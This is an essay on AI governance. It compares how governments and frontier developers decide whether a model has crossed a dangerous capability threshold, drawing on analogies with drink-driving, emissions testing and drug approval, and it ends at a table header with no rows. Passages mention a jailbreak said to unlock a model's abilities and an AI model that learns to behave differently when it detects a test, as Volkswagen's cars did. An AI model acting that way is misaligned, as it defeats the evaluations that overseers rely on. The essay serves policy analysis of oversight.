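A company may give in to a government even when it isn't certain to be punished for refusing. OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. If a day of either did a company equal harm, it would do better to ignore the government unless the chance of a shutdown was above 12/19, or about 63%. But a shutdown also breaks the products that customers have already built on the model. If a day of shutdown did five times as much harm as a day of delay, the company would do better to wait whenever the chance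 of a shutdown was above about 13%.

The Center for American Progress says the Anthropic order starkly contradicts the executive order's promise not to create licensing, but that promise covers only what Section 3 authorises, and a later clause leaves agencies' existing powers untouched. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit scheme would need a statute, existing or new, and that courts would quickly stop a scheme without one. The Commerce Department claimed authority under an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

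It is doubtful whether that statute covers AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

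No court has resolved the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same power again without having had to defend it.

Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and OpenAI called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step". The arrangement is also less transparent than ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the conditions beforehand and find out why an application failed.

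### Designation under the EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into those with "systemic risk" and those without, but nothing in the Act corresponds exactly to a finding that a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

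The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters comes to 9 × 10^24 operations if trained on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.02 × 10^25 if trained on 17 trillion, just over it. Auditors with the training records would get the same totals, but crossing the threshold would not show that the additional 13% of text had made the model dangerous.

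Crossing the line starts a procedure, set out in Article 52:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite the computing used.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that is under the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
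5. A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons.

Under the Act, the compute measurement mainly determines who has to make the argument. Above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must show that its model is an exception, and below that the Commission must make the case for designation. The threshold therefore has a legal effect but does not settle how a model is classified.

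When the Commission designates a model itself, the decision is openly a judgment, based on the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, the types of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of users. The Annex presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, but it gives no weights for combining the criteria. Two officials could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to designate a model with modest test scores and an enormous number of users.

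The capability criterion compares models with each other instead of with a level of danger. A model that can break into hospital networks would match the most advanced models this year but might be far behind them in three years, even though the hospitals might be no safer. The Commission could still keep such a model in the "systemic risk" category by relying on Annex XIII. If all models were harmless, the best of them would still meet the definition. An official therefore learns less about what a model can do from a "systemic risk" classification than from OpenAI's finding on Astra.

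The classification has milder consequences than the American order did, so a rough criterion is easier to defend. The developer of a model classified this way must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but can still release it. The Commission must act separately under Article 93 to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for a formal decision, and the developer can ask the EU's courts to annul it. The courts tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments and mostly check whether it got the facts right, followed the procedure and reasoned coherently. They would not measure the model again, but they could find that a decision had no evidence behind it.

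### California's SB 53

California leaves developers to determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

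The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a chemical weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. But the law leaves the developer to decide which capabilities could lead to such an incident, how to test for them and what result counts as crossing the threshold. Two developers could therefore set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply with the law.

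The state can enforce consistency and honesty. A large developer must follow its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. California's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the framework and for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

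A vague threshold weakens this kind of enforcement because it would be hard to prove in court that Anthropic had misapplied "significantly help". The attorney general would have a much easier case against a company that wrote a precise number into its framework. The law may therefore discourage developers from making their thresholds measurable, although publication also exposes vague wording to criticism. The rule against misleading statements may be more useful. It could at least be used to question whether "less than a factor of 2" fairly describes 1.97, though the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

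### Criteria, reasons and appeal

| | Executive Order 14409 | Letter of 12 June | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA's director, at least on the threshold | The Commerce Secretary | The Commission, with a presumption based on compute | The developer |
| Published criteria | None for the threshold | Legal grounds, but no technical standard | 10^25 operations and the list in Annex XIII | Those in the developer's own framework |
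| Reasons | Assessments shared with developers "as appropriate" | No evidence in the letter | Required for formal decisions | Public summaries of risk assessments |
| Way to contest the finding | None in the order | A lawsuit, on untested legal ground | Rebuttal, reassessment and the EU's courts | No state finding to contest |

The American arrangements have so far combined official discretion with secret testing. Officials have offered little explanation of their decisions, and others have had little power to overrule them. Both protections make discretion easier to accept, and both are part of licensing under the judgment view. Other laboratories have also had little opportunity to check the test results by their own methods, which would make secret testing easier to accept.

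The EU does better in all three respects, but partly because its question is easier to answer. Counting a model's training operations is transparent, but the total is a poor indicator of hacking ability. The NSA's classified benchmark could well be the best test of offensive cyber skill that any government has. A public finding based on it might be more useful than an EU classification, but outsiders can't judge whether it is.

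Defenders of the June order can reasonably argue that a government sometimes has to act within hours. If the Amazon technique had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, two weeks of written argument would have been far too long, and the EU's procedure for withdrawing a model might also have been too slow. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But an official who acts quickly can still attach the evidence. On the day of the order, Anthropic had already reviewed what it believed to be the report behind it and confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. If the letter had included that report and a standard for judging it, the two sides could have begun arguing that evening about whether the report met the standard.

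## How other safety regimes divide testing from approval

Regulators in older fields have also had to decide how much of a safety finding should rest on measurement and how much on judgment. When legislators set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, they make the judgment once, for all cases. Car emissions regulators make much of it when they design the laboratory test. Under US drug law, officials make it when they weigh the results of each trial.

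### The blood-alcohol limit

In October 2000, Congress told the US states to ban driving with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, or lose part of their federal highway money. Every state had passed such a law by 2004. Britain had adopted the same figure in 1967, written as 80 milligrams.

Legal alcohol limits for drivers rest on good evidence. A 2015 report by Richard Compton and Amy Berning of the US traffic safety agency compared about 3,000 drivers in crashes with about 6,000 who had not crashed. The risk of a crash was roughly double that of a sober driver at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 and four times as high at 0.08. But the risk rises smoothly, so the data can't show where to set the limit. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 in 2018. Scotland cut its limit to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in 2014 and England did not follow, so the same reading of 60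 milligrams could put a driver over the limit in Scotland but not in England. The two governments disagreed about how much risk to accept.

Police usually measure alcohol in breath rather than blood. American machines convert the result by assuming a fixed ratio, with 2,100 times as much alcohol in blood as in the same volume of breath. The real ratio varies between people. Someone whose ratio is 1,800 would have only about 0.069 grams per 100 millilitres of blood when the machine shows 0.08. Californian defendants used to argue this in court, until the legislature rewrote the offence to cover 0.08 grams per 210 litres of breath. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the state's supreme court held that the ratio no longer mattered to that charge. The offence was now defined by the breath measurement itself, just as Rockwell hardness is defined by its test procedure. This definition serves road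 safety nearly as well, because breath alcohol also predicts crashes.

Courts still hear arguments about whether a breath-testing machine was working. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), New Jersey's supreme court threw out breath tests from devices that a police sergeant had calibrated without using a NIST-traceable thermometer to check the temperature. The ruling affected more than 20,000 people. Because the state could no longer show that the readings were accurate, none of these people had to prove an error in their own.

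British drink-driving rules favour the driver when a reading is close to the limit. The legal limit in England has been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but prosecutors use the lower of two readings, and police have normally not charged anyone below 40. This safety margin is known as a guard band. But the law favours the prosecution on timing. A driver may give a sample an hour after stopping, so British courts assume that the driver had at least as much alcohol in their body while driving as when tested.

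The legal alcohol limit for drivers is probably the best working example of the measurement view. A politician chose the limit, a police officer applies it with a calibrated machine, and a judge checks the machine. The limit doesn't decide every case, though, because prosecutors in Britain and in US states can also charge a driver who is under it with being unfit to drive if they have other evidence.

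### Volkswagen and the driving cycle

US regulators also set a limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants from car exhausts. For the cars in the Volkswagen case, the limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. In the main test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that manufacturers certified to the EPA that their cars complied, and that every car sold needed a certificate from the agency. The EPA therefore decided whether a car could be sold, but it relied largely on the manufacturer's own measurements.

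Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. One car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third mostly met it, except on hilly rural roads. California's laboratory then ran the two dirtiest cars through the official cycle:

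| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Share of the limit | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 ± 0.006 | About half | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 ± 0.002 | Just over a third | 5 to 20 times the limit |

Both cars passed comfortably, and repeated runs agreed well. Any competent laboratory using the official cycle would probably have passed them too, and would have learned almost nothing about the pollution they caused. Laboratories should agree if the measurement view is right, but their agreement doesn't show that a test measures the harm it is meant to limit.

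WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens. Their software detected the test and turned on the full emissions controls only during it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the standard. The agency issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

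Diesels from many other companies also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT, the research group that commissioned the 2014 tests, later collected road measurements of European diesels built to the Euro 6 standard. Only 10% were below the legal limit, and 13% exceeded it by a factor of ten or more.

The EU responded by adding road tests, and the dispute shifted to their margin for error. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the European Commission allowed 168 in the road tests at first and 120 later. A margin that doubles the limit is a policy, even though the Commission described it as accounting for statistical and technical uncertainties. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission had no power to change the limit in this way, and that with so large a difference nobody could know whether a car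 met the standard (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed this ruling because the cities had no right to bring the case (*The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022).

In the English High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants accused several carmakers of fitting "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that weakens emissions controls outside the test. Both sides agreed that the cars had to meet the test's limits only in the test. The court held that equipment is a defeat device only if it senses the test and someone intended the controls to work differently during it. It rejected most of the main allegations but ruled against one device in Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot-Citroën models. The claimants' lawyers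 said the court's interpretation was significantly narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal as *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

Like Volkswagen's software, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. But engineers wrote the software to do this, whereas a model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it. A defeat-device law that required intent would not cover such a model.

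Cars are also easier to check than AI models. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen up a mountain and measure its emissions directly. An AI model usually runs on its developer's servers, and no tester can watch a representative sample of biological attacks to see how much the model helped. Even with cars, the High Court found that road data were hard to interpret and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx emissions was entirely satisfactory.

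### The approval of aducanumab

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies before a new drug can be sold. The manufacturer runs the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether they are good enough rather than relying on a number alone.

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, the trials' results differed. The FDA's label reports them on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on a placebo, a 22% reduction. In Study 301, patients on the high dose declined by 0.03 points more than those on a placebo.

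Averaging the trials, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of about 0.17 points. If the drug did nothing, trials of this size would show a difference at least that large about one time in ten, so the combined result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Supporters of the drug argued that more patients in Study 302 had received the full dose for long enough. That might be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

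On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether Study 302 could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*). The agency's own statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company show an effect on a surrogate outcome, a marker "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate here was plaque. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Cavazzoni wrote for the agency that the drug had reduced plaque in every study that looked for it, and had reduced it more at higher doses and over longer periods. The dispute was over whether less plaque meant slower decline, and few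 people questioned the plaque measurement itself.

The advisers never got to discuss that question. BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* quotes Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, telling them in November, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." Three of them resigned over the approval, according to Medical Xpress' *Three FDA advisers quit over agency approval of aduhelm* (2021). Pink Sheet's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility* notes that the European Medicines Agency recommended rejecting the drug, and that Biogen withdrew its European application before the agency finished re-examining it. Two experienced regulators reached opposite conclusions from largely the same trials, though neither had made a measurement error.

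The FDA's choice was defensible. Later antibodies that clear plaque, such as lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in their trials, which makes relying on plaque look more reasonable than it did in 2021. The more serious complaint is that the agency changed the standard of success after seeing the results, though it explained its reasons publicly and required another trial to confirm the benefit. It gave Biogen nine years for that trial, but in January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the study early, so the trial won't show whether the FDA was right about aducanumab.

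An AI evaluation is also a surrogate measure. A regulator who restricts a model because it writes good virus protocols is betting that the protocols predict real harm, much as the FDA bet that plaque predicts dementia. The AI regulator has less evidence, because a drug company can eventually count how many patients got worse, but nobody can run a trial to confirm that a model's evaluation results predict a catastrophe.

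### How US courts review technical findings

American judges have had to decide how closely to review an agency's science, and their rulings suggest what would happen if a developer challenged a finding that its model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA's policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, so it asked how low a limit industry could afford without asking whether 10 parts per million endangered workers. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million of investment in equipment and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

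The Supreme Court struck down the limit. In the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit. He called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". He did not demand certainty or say exactly how large a risk must be to count as significant. According to the summary in ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Chief Justice Burger added that the Secretary of Labor has wide discretion to decide which risks are significant once he has properly considered the facts. In 1987, OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk.

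This decision would make it hard for a government to copy the AI companies' most cautious rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OSHA reasoned similarly when it acted because nobody could show that a low dose was safe. Under a statute worded like OSHA's, an agency would need positive evidence of a significant risk before it restricted a model. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as it does with drug companies.

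Three years later, the Court was much more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, while admitting that water might get in. Justice O'Connor (1983), writing for a unanimous Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, upheld the assumption. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it by overestimating the radiation that would escape before the site was sealed. The Commission was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

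The two decisions can be reconciled because OSHA had skipped a finding that its statute required, while the Commission had made its finding and explained it. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* quotes O'Connor's description of the zero as "a policy judgment", so she did not mistake it for a measurement. American courts therefore defer most to agencies where the science is least settled, but they expect a record of the agency's reasoning, and would have little to defer to if the agency withheld its evidence and reasons.

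In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive. The Court left in place the deferential standards for reviewing an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. It repeated this distinction in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, telling judges to defer to agencies on technical and predictive questions in environmental reviews.

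Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order against Anthropic raised both a legal and a factual question. The legal question was whether export control law covers remote use of an AI model, and after *Loper Bright* courts don't have to defer to the department's answer. Judges would normally defer considerably to officials on the factual question, which was whether the Amazon jailbreak could unlock the abilities of Mythos 5. But they might not have reviewed it at all, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

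A phrase like "significantly help" falls in between. If Congress wrote it into a statute, judges would decide what it means in general, and an agency would decide whether a particular model fits. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress could also expressly leave the definition to the agency, which would have to stay within the limits Congress set.

### When a bright line works

A bright line is a fixed limit that settles a case without further argument. The drink-driving limit works as a bright line because a driver's alcohol level is stable enough to measure, its link to harm is known, laboratories agree on the test, and the public tolerates the errors. The other regimes had more trouble because each lacked at least one of these conditions.

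| Condition | Blood alcohol | NOx on the old test cycle | Amyloid plaque | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable quantity | Yes, falls at a roughly known rate | No, changed outside the laboratory | Mostly | No, rises with better elicitation |
| Known link to harm or benefit | Yes, from crash data | Yes for real emissions, not for test results | Disputed in 2021 | Partial for cyberattacks, weak for biological weapons |
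| Agreed test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Emerging for cyberattacks, not for uplift |
| Tolerable errors | Yes | Yes for one car, not for a whole fleet | Disputed | Depends on what the finding triggers |

Stability is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Alcohol leaves the blood at around 0.015 grams per 100 millilitres an hour, so an expert can estimate an earlier level from a later one. Testers have no comparable rate for converting an AI model's score from one computing budget to another. Training compute is stable but only loosely linked to harm.

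The drink-driving analogy fails in three more ways. Police test so many drivers that researchers can use crash records to check how well the limit works, but frontier models are too few and too different from one another for a similar check. A mistake about one driver endangers a handful of people, while a mistake about one model could affect everyone within reach of the people who misuse it. Attackers who learn where a model's threshold lies can also look for a route that the test doesn't cover, whereas knowing the legal limit doesn't help a driver evade a blood test.

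Errors are easier to accept when a finding has milder consequences. OSHA's benzene rule limited exposure to 1 part per million and also set an "action level" of 0.5 parts per million, above which employers had to monitor the air regularly and give workers medical examinations. Industry fought the limit all the way to the Supreme Court, where neither the idea of an action level nor its figure was in dispute. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the EU's compute threshold serve a similar purpose for AI. A false alarm leads to some extra testing or paperwork, so a rough number is good enough. A rough number is much harder to defend when it is used to clear a model for release or take it off the market.

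A regime with a fixed limit can also provide for cases the limit misses. Police can arrest a driver who is under the alcohol limit but can't walk straight, but prosecutors then have to prove unfitness with evidence such as an officer's observations or a doctor's examination, and the driver can contest it in court. Similarly, an AI authority could have the power to restrict a model that passed a novice trial but then solved a problem for several virologists. The authority would have to prove the danger with evidence, and the developer could contest it in court.

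## Which institution should decide

Treating the decision that a model crossed a threshold as a measurement leads to a different institution than treating it as a regulatory judgment, partly because the two leave room for different kinds of challenge. Someone disputing a measurement can ask whether the instrument was working, as a driver can with a breath test, whereas someone disputing a regulatory judgment has to argue with the regulator's reasons, as a drug company does when the FDA rejects its drug.

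If deciding that a model crossed a threshold is a measurement, a testing body can do it. The body needs skilled staff, independence from the developer and full access to the model, and it needs to publish its methods so that another laboratory can repeat the work. A developer that disagrees with the result can ask for a second test. The testing body doesn't need authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, because whoever set the threshold has already decided that.

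If deciding that a model crossed a threshold is a regulatory judgment, the decision should belong to an authority that has a legal mandate to weigh the danger, gives its reasons in public and has to defend them on appeal. Skill at testing models does not by itself qualify an institution for that role.

Neither arrangement fits the evidence on its own, because a laboratory can measure a model's success rate but not how much worse it is to miss a dangerous capability than to raise a false alarm. The work therefore has to be split, and the 2026 proposals split it differently.

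### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law from June 2026, would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the abilities and safeguards of the most capable models before release and recommend changes. CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

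The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. If CAISI then missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wants several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper". This is reasonable, and developers may be more open with a tester that can't block their product. But under OpenAI's plan, the company that sells a model still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

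In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes. Publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release, and a lawsuit afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Khan also objects that the deadline weakens the rule most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could evaluate three models a month and five companies each submitted one, two models could be released before their evaluations were finished. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

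Khan's more basic objection is that the plan relies on measurement methods that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI self-improvement, and Khan argues that the same is true even of cyber and biological capabilities. The objection is too sweeping for cyberattacks, where the UK's AISI already compares models under standard conditions, but it is fair for self-improvement, where METR's study of Anthropic found a wide range of plausible answers.

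OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the missing methods with developers and others. CAISI can hardly avoid working with the developers, because they have much of the expertise. But a company that helps define the test for self-improvement also helps define what counts as dangerous. Khan recommends that CAISI keep the final say over the methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI had working methods, California's SB 53 could lose its force with nothing effective in its place.

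CAISI is also small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to consider them. OpenAI could reply that its plan would help, since it would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and respond to them.

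### Anthropic's plan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that a third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. The company's framework, published alongside the essay, is more tentative and offers legislators a set of options that they can combine (Anthropic, 2026).

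Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models, put questions to the company and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
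2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One optional safeguard would require it to go to court for any of these. Another, "cabined discretion", would let it act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

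Cabined discretion resembles the measurement view, because the agency only checks whether a listed condition holds. But the fourth condition includes the word "significant", and in practice the evaluator, which may be a private organisation, would decide what that means. The agency would have no power to weigh the danger itself, even though it is the body that answers to the public.

The agency could still contest a clearance it disliked by attacking the evaluator's competence instead of its conclusion, because the second condition lets the agency assess an evaluator's qualifications "qualitatively". The fourth condition also gives developers a reason to play down risk in their own reports, since an honest finding of significant risk would expose them to penalties.

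The best argument for limiting the agency's discretion is what happened days after Anthropic published the framework, when the Commerce Secretary restricted Fable 5 based on his own view of the jailbreak. Under the framework, he would have needed an assessment that found a significant risk, or one of the other violations. The framework would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, so it would have mattered that weaker models found the same flaws.

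The outcome can then depend heavily on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose five evaluators are qualified, and each has an independent 30% chance of clearing a borderline model. A developer that can consult all five before choosing one has an 83% chance of finding at least one that will clear it. If an agency assigns an evaluator at random, the chance is 30%. Anthropic recognises this problem and suggests assigning evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and paying them from a common fund.

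Some evaluators may work inside a developer for months and learn things that a short test of the finished model would miss. METR's work on Anthropic's internal data is the closest example so far, but Anthropic controlled both the access and the redactions. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the company's assumptions. A legal right of access would at least free them from depending on the company's goodwill, but they would still be testers with no power to order the company to do anything.

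### The bills in Congress

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, relies on private assessors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and would license "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

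A developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the summary doesn't mention any power for CAISI to block a model, and Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defended private assessors as more agile than a federal regulator. Khan doubts that the country needs private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them directly.

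In July, Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the licensed assessors for the largest developers and adds a power to stop a model. If an assessor decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
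2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, must show the developer all the information behind the order, and has the burden of proof.
3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

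This is close to what the judgment view requires, and it would have improved on the 12 June order. The order would have had to state the conditions for ending it. Anthropic could have applied to have it lifted, submitted its comparison with weaker models and received an answer within 14 days. But no court could have reviewed a provisional order during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could also pick the officer who hears the developer's case.

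The bill would also bar every other part of the government, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That ban might not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence instead.

Two parts of the bill give the Secretary more discretion than they first appear to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and it defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a disaster. "Imminent" therefore applies to the risk rather than to the harm, so a model in public use could arguably qualify even if nobody expects an attack soon. And the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published any could act without an assessment.

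Congress had not passed any of this by the autumn, as Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

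### Outside assessors for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) starts from Executive Order 14409 instead of a new law. According to the paper, the order lets the NSA's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The paper argues against this arrangement because outside experts could not catch a mistake.

The Federation would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers both manageable.

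These centres would be well protected from the developers' influence but less so from the government's. The Defense Department would designate them, and the NSA is part of that department. The Federation counts the centres' existing work with the agencies in the order as an advantage. That work does help with speed and secrecy, but a centre may hesitate to tell a regular client that its threshold makes no sense. A useful safeguard would be to send the assessors' reports, including any dissent, to members of Congress with clearances.

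CAISI has had the same problem inside the government. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. A testing body therefore needs protection from politicians as well as from developers. Private evaluators are better protected from politicians than government laboratories are, but less protected from developers.

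Security agencies still have a role that others can't easily fill, because they know more about what hostile states and criminal groups can do. That knowledge matters most for the threat model and for deciding how hard testers should try. The NSA could tell CAISI to test a model the way an attacker with $100,000 and a stolen copy of the weights would, without revealing why it chose that figure. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this work don't yet exist in usable form.

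But an agency with secret knowledge of attackers doesn't have to make the final decision. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) prefer to start with voluntary reviews at CAISI. They note that security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control and have had little to do with regulating domestic industry.

The FRONTIER Act's hearing clause makes no exception for classified information, so a Secretary who relied on intelligence would apparently have to show it to the developer or leave it out of the case. An amendment could let a judge, or a lawyer for the developer with a security clearance, see it instead.

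### One borderline model

Consider the model from the earlier example, which scored 46% against a threshold of 50%. Its testers report a 16% chance that it has crossed. If they correct for the elicitation gap, the chance is 57%. Here is what each design would do with the 16%:

| Design | Who decides | On what ground | Who can challenge the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
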